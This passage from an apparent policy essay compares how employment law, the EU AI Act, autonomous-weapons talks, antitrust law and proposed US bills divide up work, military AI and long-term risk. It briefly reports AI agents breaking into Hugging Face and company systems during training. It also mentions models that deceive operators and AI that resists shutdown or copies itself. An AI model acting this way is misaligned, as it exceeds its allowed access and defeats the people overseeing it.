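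A few meetings have covered both civilian and military AI. The UN Security Council can discuss any threat to international peace, and in September 2025 its members debated both the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it, without aiming to reach a decision. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 62 states signed a declaration whose topics included the future of work. The summit also produced a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

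### Rules about work

National employment law deals with most of the harm from automation, usually without mentioning AI. In the EU, an employer planning mass redundancies must consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority. American federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice. These rules apply whether robots, cheap imports or bad management caused the cuts. They would help the 2,000 packers in the earlier example prepare and perhaps bargain, but wouldn't give them a right to keep their jobs.

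The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, writes conventions that bind the countries that ratify them. Its 1982 convention on dismissal, which France has ratified and the United States hasn't, requires employers to have a valid reason connected with the worker's ability or conduct, or with the needs of the business. A worker dismissed by software because of a broken conveyor belt could argue that the reason was invalid, but a company that automated the whole warehouse could cite the needs of the business to justify dismissing its workers.

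The ILO has also long made exceptions for armed forces. Its 1948 convention on the right to organise lets each country decide how far that right applies to soldiers and police. A union may therefore be able to bargain over AI in a hospital but not in an army barracks.

The AI Act adds rules about software that makes decisions about workers. It bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes software for:

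- choosing whom to hire;
- deciding on promotion or dismissal;
- assigning tasks on the basis of someone's behaviour or personal traits;
- monitoring performance.

A high-risk system must let people understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The employer must assign trained, competent people with the authority to do this, and must tell workers and their representatives before using the system. Countries and collective agreements can add stronger protections for workers. But the July 2026 amendment delayed the duties for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. It also relaxed a wider duty to make staff competent with AI. Employers previously had to ensure this competence, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they must take measures to support it.

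These oversight rules resemble the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, since the overseer needs both knowledge and authority. They would make it harder to defend a personnel manager who approves 300 dismissals an hour. But they don't set a minimum time for each decision or a share of planted errors that the manager must catch. The UN panel found that human oversight in general has not become a measurable requirement.

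The Act also covers decisions about particular workers much better than it covers the number of jobs. An employer could meet every requirement for its hiring software and still stop hiring. Because of the military exclusion, the Act will require trained people to oversee software that ranks job applicants but not software that ranks military targets, where the law of war applies instead.

The table summarises who may deal with what.

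| Law or body | Work | Military AI | Long-term risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Decisions about workers, not the number of jobs | Excluded | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding |
| Council of Europe treaty | Through human rights | Defence excluded, national security optional | Through human rights and democracy | Binding on countries that join |
| UN panel | Yes | Excluded | Yes | None |
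| Global Dialogue | Not by name | Excluded | Through AI safety and oversight | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Not covered | Yes | None |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | No | Autonomous weapons only | Not as such | None yet, though it could lead to a treaty |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No | Yes | Not as such | None |
| REAIM summits | No | Yes | Not as such | None |
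| ILO | Yes | Countries may exempt armed forces from some rules | No | Conventions bind countries that ratify them |
| National employment law | Yes | Often has special rules for soldiers | No | Binding |

None of these laws or bodies has a mandate for all three subjects. The binding rules are also uneven. Old and detailed laws cover workers, a few recent statutes cover the most capable models, and the general law of war covers military AI, which has no treaty of its own.

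### Why the exclusions exist

Some organisations lack the legal power to regulate every use of AI. The EU has only the powers that its member states give it, and its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each state. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work, so a treaty on AI was never likely to cover it.

Recital 24 also justifies excluding armies from the AI Act on the ground that public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. This reason is sensible but limited, because the law of war applies in armed conflict and intelligence agencies do much of their work in peacetime. The recital bases their exclusion on the states' sole responsibility for national security and on the special needs of security work.

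That argument from legal powers can be disputed. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to hand over data for national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the Act's exemption conflicts with earlier rulings by covering private companies as well as the state, and that a future ruling could narrow it. The EU has also become less strict about separating the two fields when it promotes AI. Bruun and colleagues note that the EU's 2025 strategy for spreading AI includes defence among 11 priority sectors.

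Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A regulator checking hiring software can demand its documentation and test results. The same records for a targeting system would list the vehicles it fails to recognise, which an enemy could exploit. An army could let inspectors with security clearance read them, but most civilian AI regulators have few such inspectors.

The exclusions also make agreement easier. EU negotiators settled Article 2(3) in the final stage of their talks, and the General Assembly adopted the UN resolution without a vote after diplomats tightened its military limit. The drafts don't record why anyone asked for the limit, so this doesn't prove that it secured the agreement. But the Assembly can't have excluded military AI for lack of legal power, because it passes other resolutions on the subject.

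A good defence of the AI Act's military exclusions rests on two reasons. First, leaving armies out protected the rules for everyone else, because defence ministries would probably have demanded secrecy rules and looser requirements, and some of these might have ended up applying to employers as well. Second, high-risk products that comply with the Act carry the EU's CE mark, and putting that mark on an autonomous weapon would make it look as if European regulators had morally approved the weapon.

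This argument is persuasive for a regulator that inspects products and punishes companies, but much less so for the UN panel, which only reviews published research and has no power over anyone. Reading a published study of military AI would reveal no secrets. Excluding military AI may still have been necessary to create the panel, but it means governments get a scientific assessment of AI that omits one of its most dangerous uses.

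### One model in an office, an army and a laboratory

If an American company sells a very capable general-purpose model in the EU, the AI Act requires it to document the model and to assess and reduce its most serious risks. Many developers follow a voluntary code that helps them meet these duties. According to Bruun and colleagues, developers who follow the code assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

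An insurer that buys access to an AI model faces few special rules when employees use it to draft letters. If the personnel department uses it to rank job applicants, data-protection and discrimination law already apply, and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. If the insurer then closes its claims office because the model can do the work, redundancy law mainly governs the closure, and the Act has little bearing on it.

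A European army buys access too, and its analysts use the model to sort possible targets. The Act does not cover this use, but the law of war does. A treaty also requires most European countries to review whether new weapons are legal, though they may disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon. Suppliers may also face requirements through their contracts. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by Modulos, which sells compliance software, explains that NATO's principles for AI and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons apply to suppliers in this way.

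The developer still has duties under the Act because it also sells the model to civilians. But the code's four default risks don't include the model mistaking a clinic for a command post. If the developer built a separate system only for the army, the Act wouldn't apply to it.

Some uses inside the army are hard to classify. Its personnel office might use the same model to choose between applicants for a civilian job as a canteen cook. The employer is military, but hiring a cook is hardly a military purpose in the usual sense. The applicants' rights under the Act could depend on whether a court gave more weight to the employer or to the purpose.

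The developer also uses the model in its own laboratory to write code for a successor. The Act excludes AI made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market. The first exclusion doesn't cover this model, because the developer sells it to the public. AI systems that weren't made solely for research remain under the Act when people use them for research, according to the recital on research reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. But AI research isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act's rules on human oversight don't apply to it.

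The successor is harder to place, because lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that its developer uses internally before release. The Act excludes testing, but not tests in real-world conditions. Its drafters don't seem to have had in mind a case like that of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during training and evaluation although no one had planned a real-world test. California's SB 53 is clearer about internal use, requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses.

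| Where people use the model | Main rules | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office, ranking applicants | Data-protection and discrimination law, and the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027 | Regulators and courts |
| Office, replacing staff | Redundancy law and collective agreements | Labour authorities, unions and courts |
| Army, sorting targets | Law of war, weapons reviews and contract terms | Mostly the armed forces themselves |
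| Laboratory, writing code with the released model | The Act's duties for general-purpose models, and SB 53 | The European Commission and California |
| Laboratory, using an unreleased successor | SB 53 and the developer's own framework; the Act's role is disputed | California and the developer |

The model moves easily between these settings. It leaves the laboratory when the company releases it, and an army can start using it with a contract and a login. A military system can come back under the Act when the police use it. But Article 2 doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator when a system enters or leaves the Act's scope. If army analysts find that the model often treats outdated records as current, the Act doesn't require them to warn the insurer that uses the same model to check claims.

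## Why states and companies resist joint rules

Governments set the boundaries between these laws and bodies, so they could change them. But in 2026, after more than ten years of talks, they couldn't agree to negotiate binding rules even on autonomous weapons alone. The resistance has several causes, and dealing with work, weapons and long-term risk together would reduce some of them and make others worse.

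### The veto in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In November 2026 the members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where the main question was whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Most member states wanted to negotiate, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members, just over half, that were ready to negotiate. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

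The United States and Russia were the main opponents in the talks on autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the American position had hardened over the six months to September. The United States had formally approached at least six countries for support. It, Russia, India and Turkey preferred something like guidelines to a treaty.

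The position of some other countries is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes European and NATO states as willing to accept a new protocol (a treaty added to the convention), but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that wanted a non-binding agreement. It counts China as willing, whereas KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that Amnesty International had earlier grouped China with countries that preferred national guidelines or existing law.

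Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Members had used procedure this way before. The president of an earlier meeting got the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording of the proposed mandate through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

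| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

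The majority made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and delegates heard informally that its negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold thinks both countries weakened the text, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia stalled.

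The conference ended on 21 November. Under its mandate, an expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the group should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

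Switzerland called the result a "significant step forward". ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

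The critics seem closer to the truth. Any member can still block the group's draft, and later its adoption as a binding protocol, so Russia and the United States gave up very little. The mandate does keep the subject on the agenda, and it does not rule out a treaty.

The American case against a treaty deserves a hearing, though. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, summarises a working paper that Washington submitted on 4 November. It makes four main points:

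- Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons.
- Governments can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes.
- A treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it.
- Nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996, a group of governments negotiated one separately and completed it by the end of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Several European countries near Russia have since decided to leave because they think they may need mines against Russia, which isn't bound by the ban.

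The argument about speed is weaker, because Washington proposed five more years of work on its non-binding rules. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in earlier treaty talks, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

On the last point, both sides may be thinking of different weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know whom or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. That warning fits a drone searching a city for people much better than it fits a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. This difference is a good reason to treat the two weapons differently, which a treaty could do.

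Supporters of a treaty could go to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Russian and American opposition didn't stop the Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2025. A treaty that began there could proceed without the main opponents, but it wouldn't bind them.

Putting all three domains into a single treaty negotiated by consensus would make this obstacle worse. A country that accepted limits on weapons could still block the text because of a clause on redundancy pay or the inspection of data centres. Negotiators sometimes overcome a veto by offering a concession on another subject, but it's hard to think of a concession on jobs that would persuade Russia to give up autonomous drones.

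### What Trump and Xi put in writing

During the week of the Geneva conference, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) quotes both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

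Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Bot Mutiny, the American delegation in Geneva cited the leaders' discussion of human control but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

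"Involved" and "under control" mean different things. An analyst with ten seconds per target is involved but barely in control. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that combined several extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch. An army could comply with such a ban while its drones chose their own targets, as long as someone could recall them. Until the two governments define these terms in writing, neither can accuse the other of breaking its word.

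In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrow principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written summary of the meeting. This required little sacrifice, because neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Limiting autonomous drones would require a larger one, because armies expect to gain from them.

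A government that refuses limits on drones that attack without human approval has a serious argument. When jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, an army that requires a person to approve each attack may lose its drones while its enemy's keep fighting. If the enemy ignores the rule, the army that obeys it may lose the war, and civilians may then live under a government that respects no rules.

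But a country can face that danger and still want a treaty. Ukraine depends on drones and is fighting Russia, the treaty's chief opponent, yet Bot Mutiny reports that it was among the states that expressed support for a protocol or willingness to accept one. Ukraine may expect a treaty to ban only the worst weapons, or think that Russia has more to gain from having no limits.

Presidents have authority over trade, armies and technology policy, so a summit is one of the few places where they can deal with several domains together. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the two countries had already announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. That channel could be useful in more than one domain. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign power station, for example, the victim needs to know quickly whether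 it's an attack or an accident.

Linking the domains helps leaders strike a deal but makes the deal more fragile, because a dispute about one subject can stop progress on the others. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. If a single deal covered both military AI and loss of control over AI, a dispute over drones could end cooperation on both.

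### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most capable AI models belong to companies that sell them to the public, so a defence ministry that wants one has to accept or change the seller's terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The two later disagreed sharply over Anthropic's limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop either limit. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, but accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence. He also worried that surveillance law had fallen behind. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

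The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company decide how the armed forces operate.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for spying or sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract and its technical safeguards still prevented their use for domestic mass surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons.

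Anthropic sued in March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The government argued that a supplier with such strong objections might alter or disable its model during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do this once a model was running on the military's closed networks.

The courts reached different results. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the two designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the company's right to free speech. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a war. Neither court had yet fully decided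 the case.

The government has a good argument for its position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier could veto military uses it disliked, a few executives would have influence over war that nobody gave them. A company could also misuse that power, for instance by refusing to help defend a country where it had no customers.

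However, this is an argument for public rules, and Congress hadn't passed any that settled the two disputed uses. When a government says it doesn't intend to do something but won't promise not to, a supplier may reasonably want the promise in writing. The government can also choose other suppliers without trying to damage the one that refused.

Anthropic's limits constrained the Pentagon only until it found another supplier. One company's voluntary limits are therefore a weak form of arms control when its rivals have similar products. A law that applied to every supplier would be stronger, because no company would lose a contract by obeying it.

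This dispute already linked civilian and military uses of AI, to the company's disadvantage. Trump's order covered agencies that used Claude only for office work, so the government could use its office contracts as leverage in an argument about weapons. Joint rules could ease the problem if they required a ministry to give separate reasons for dropping a supplier from civilian work. Without such a rule, putting more of the government's AI purchases under one authority would give the government even more power over a company that refused its demands.

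### The lawsuit over slowing down

When competition makes companies cut their testing, the obvious remedy is to agree to slow down together. But competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to prevent such agreements. If four bakeries agree to sell less bread, customers pay more, and a court usually won't excuse the bakers because they meant well.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). On that theory, customers are paying for worse products than competition would have produced.

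The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Competitors may reach the same opinion separately and say so in public. American courts have also long protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. A chief executive is therefore fairly safe telling Congress that everyone should slow down, but not calling a rival and offering to delay a model if the rival does the same.

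A safety motive might not protect companies that agree on joint rules from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an association can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

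Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without this risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. Both could be right, because the law treats some kinds of cooperation more strictly than others. Companies can probably already share a method for detecting deceptive models, but agreeing on when to release the next model is much riskier.

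A 1969 case shows why people distrust such waivers. American carmakers had agreed to work together on reducing exhaust fumes. The Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI companies could do something similar, for example by agreeing that a safety test was too immature to use. A waiver could also help the largest companies set standards that smaller ones couldn't afford to meet.

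In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance worked in 2014, when the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks, as long as they didn't share prices or business plans. Regulators could state just as clearly that companies may exchange test results and reports of dangerous incidents. That still wouldn't allow companies to agree to a pause, so anyone who thinks a pause is necessary has reason to want legislation instead.

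Joining the domains makes this obstacle worse, and a wider waiver that also covered work and weapons would be a mistake. If companies could discuss how fast to automate jobs, they might also agree on what to pay the workers who remained. If they jointly refused to sell to the Pentagon without limits on autonomous weapons, courts could treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. AI companies acting on conscience might do better, since the lawyers wanted money, but few would want to be the test case.

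### What inspectors can check

New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, satellites could watch the silos, and neither country could quickly build a hundred new missiles.

An inspector who looks at a drone learns much less, because the same drone, with the same camera and chip, can wait for a pilot's order or attack by itself, depending on its software. The army could show inspectors the permitted version and install the other one later that day. It could also copy the forbidden version to thousands of drones at almost no cost. Even an honest army would hesitate to show its code, because an enemy who read it might learn how to fool the drone.

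One of the better arguments against a weapons treaty is that it would mainly restrain the countries least likely to abuse the weapons. Journalists, courts and legislators would make it difficult for a democracy to cheat for long, while a dictatorship could sign the treaty and ignore it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make cheating harder. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a record of each attack, including evidence of the operator's decision. The army would calculate a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents, and deposit the code. Inspectors who later had questions about an attack could ask for the record and detect any changes, because an altered record would no longer match the fingerprint.

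Inspectors would need to check only a sample of attacks. If they examined 3% at random and an army had broken the rule in 100 attacks, they would have about a 95% chance of examining at least one violation. An army could still evade the checks by leaving an attack unrecorded, or by inventing the operator's decision before depositing the fingerprint.

Another approach is to set limits that outsiders can check without inspecting a weapon's software. The ICRC has recommended restricting the kinds of target an autonomous weapon may attack and the area and time in which it operates. If a drone hits a car 200 kilometres from the battlefield, the strike leaves evidence of a violation.

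Many proposals for rules on the most capable models start with computer chips, because training these models requires thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, companies would keep records of how they trained it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Inspectors could then check, without copying the whole model, whether a company had broken a limit on training. The system would be less useful for controlling drones, which need only small, common chips.

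A treaty can also do some good without inspections. The weapons convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, but armies haven't widely used such lasers. That is only a modest precedent for autonomous weapons, because they offer armies much more than blinding lasers did.

Joining the domains would make verification easier in one respect. An army and a civilian company may train models on the same kinds of chip, so one system for tracking chips could help verify both a limit on dangerous training and an agreement on military AI. Inspections would be harder to combine. A government might let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre but refuse to let them into the next building, where the same company does classified work. The company could then move forbidden training into the building that inspectors cannot enter.

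## What an integrated approach would have to contain

A single treaty on work, weapons and long-term risk would probably fail, but governments could join the subjects more loosely. There are roughly four degrees of integration:

- Shared evidence: the same scientists study all three subjects, and each authority then makes its own decisions.
- Shared principles: the authorities also accept a common standard, such as a list of decisions that no machine may make.
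- A duty to coordinate: each authority keeps its powers but has to inform the others, consider how its plans affect them and answer their objections.
- A single authority: one body writes and enforces the rules for everything.

Suppose a defence ministry wants to put a new AI model into service within 30 days. Shared evidence would let its officials read how such a short deadline affects testing. Shared principles would also commit them to leaving lethal decisions to people. A duty to coordinate would require them to ask the AI regulator and the labour ministry for objections, and to answer them, before going ahead. Under a single authority, somebody outside the ministry would decide.

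### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can still support the same rule. A civil rights lawyer may want companies to keep records of what their AI agents do so that victims can sue. A safety researcher may want the same records to catch agents that deceive their supervisors. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two groups cooperate through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they support a measure for different reasons.

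The term comes from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it for judges who agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it. The most famous example Stix and Maas give is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that its supporters agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

Stix and Maas set two conditions. The disagreement has to look intractable, either because no evidence will settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. Both sides also have to share an urgent practical problem. The dispute over extinction meets the first condition. Whether AI meets the second is a matter of judgement, and Stix and Maas admit that others may not think it urgent enough. That doubt was more reasonable in 2021 than it has been since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

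They also assume that experts have more influence when they act together, and cite three cases in support. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley made nanotechnology researchers look divided. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on safety standards for altering DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

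The paper suggests four areas for cooperation, which do not include job losses: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against disinformation, and protection against manipulation and surveillance.

Such agreements can be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know which cases their agreement covers. The lawyer and the safety researcher might disagree as soon as a victim asked to read the records, if the researcher feared that publishing them would help attackers. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

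Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is agreement on a principle too vague to act on, such as that developers should ensure "responsible AI development". The debate then ends without producing a policy. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be concrete enough. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while writing the paper, and that group's guidelines are a fair example of the problem.

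### The call for AI red lines

In September 2025, three research and policy organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on enforceable international bans by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Kate Crawford, who has called talk of extinction a distraction, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers extinction a serious danger.

The organisers give examples of two kinds:

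- Forbidden uses: letting AI launch nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, passing off an AI as a human, harming children, and manipulating whole populations.
- Forbidden behaviours: attacking critical infrastructure, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation, and continuing to run after people have lost control and want to stop it.

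The OECD explains that a system may be capable of a forbidden use, such as surveillance, even though nobody is allowed to deploy it that way. Bans on uses therefore apply mostly to users, and developers are mostly the ones bound by bans on behaviours. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier list by Chinese and Western scientists, concentrated on behaviours. The 2025 call added uses, which brought in subjects that matter more to human rights lawyers and arms control campaigners.

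The call doesn't mention extinction. In the online discussion of *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, an organiser explained that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, because that loss would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. The call is an example of an incompletely theorized agreement, since people can sign it whether they fear for the species or only for the rights of people under surveillance.

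The campaign has the weaknesses that Stix and Maas predicted. It doesn't endorse any particular red line, so its signatories have agreed that there should be lines but not where to draw them. People are also likely to disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires once someone applies it. Amnesty International USA argues that such control isn't possible with current military AI, and that even systems that only recommend targets can lead people to rubber-stamp the recommendations. A general could sign a red line requiring meaningful human control and still think an analyst's ten-second approval satisfies it.

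The line on self-improvement has a similar problem. If a research director approves an AI agent's plan every Monday without understanding it, the agent still has explicit human authorisation. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that such approval might barely slow an intelligence explosion.

The call lists mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but none of the example red lines deals with jobs. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at each of their workshops, and jobs weren't one of them. This may be because a red line forbids something under all circumstances, and few people want to forbid every case of software replacing a clerk. A red line could forbid firing people without any human decision, and California's vetoed SB 7 came close to that. The number of jobs has to be addressed through taxes, retraining and bargaining.

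Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that two camps that share a platform and divide up the subjects may only appear united. The list of red lines carries this risk, because each camp can contribute its own lines without considering how they affect the others. But through the list, people who rarely cooperate made the same request, which is useful if they go on to define the lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) is a step towards defining them, with sections on loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and human rights, and one on the tensions.

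Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026. The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree, but one participant replied that the convention had no inspections and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The organisers had already asked for verification partly for that reason.

### The Risk Evaluation bill

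The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Anyone who refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

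The testers would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition joins several concerns:

- loss of control;
- the risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another enemy of the US government turns the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
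- scheming, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators;
- an attempt at any of these.

The labour clause fits badly with the rest because a tester can check in a laboratory whether a model tries to deceive people, but not how many clerks an insurer will dismiss. The "and" in the clause also lets a lawyer argue that civil liberties, competition and labour markets must all be harmed before anything counts as an incident.

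The bill's definition is broad, but its clause on weapons leaves out the American armed forces' own use of AI. Its definition of loss of control is probably too wide, because it includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. A chatbot that answered in English when told to use French might count as a loss of control.

The bill would also let a developer release a model that did badly, as long as the developer had taken part in the programme. The department would have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight covering threats to labour markets as well as to humanity's existence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. So the bill would mostly make developers help produce shared evidence, and leave the harder choices for later.

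The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists its latest action as referral to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day the senators introduced it. The senators asked for a vote a year later, after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But the Speaker of the House had signalled that his chamber wouldn't act before the November election. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill or two rival proposals. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

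Newer proposals are narrower and stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the provisions the paper describes deals with jobs or military use.

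### One central body or several linked ones

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol encouraged companies to replace some of them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Other treaties dealt with climate change, and governments didn't agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the protocol until 2016.

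Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use this case to show what can happen when no central body manages overlapping treaties. The spillover was real, and governments took 29 years to correct it. But they did so by amending the Montreal Protocol, which means that slightly widening a specialised body's task was enough.

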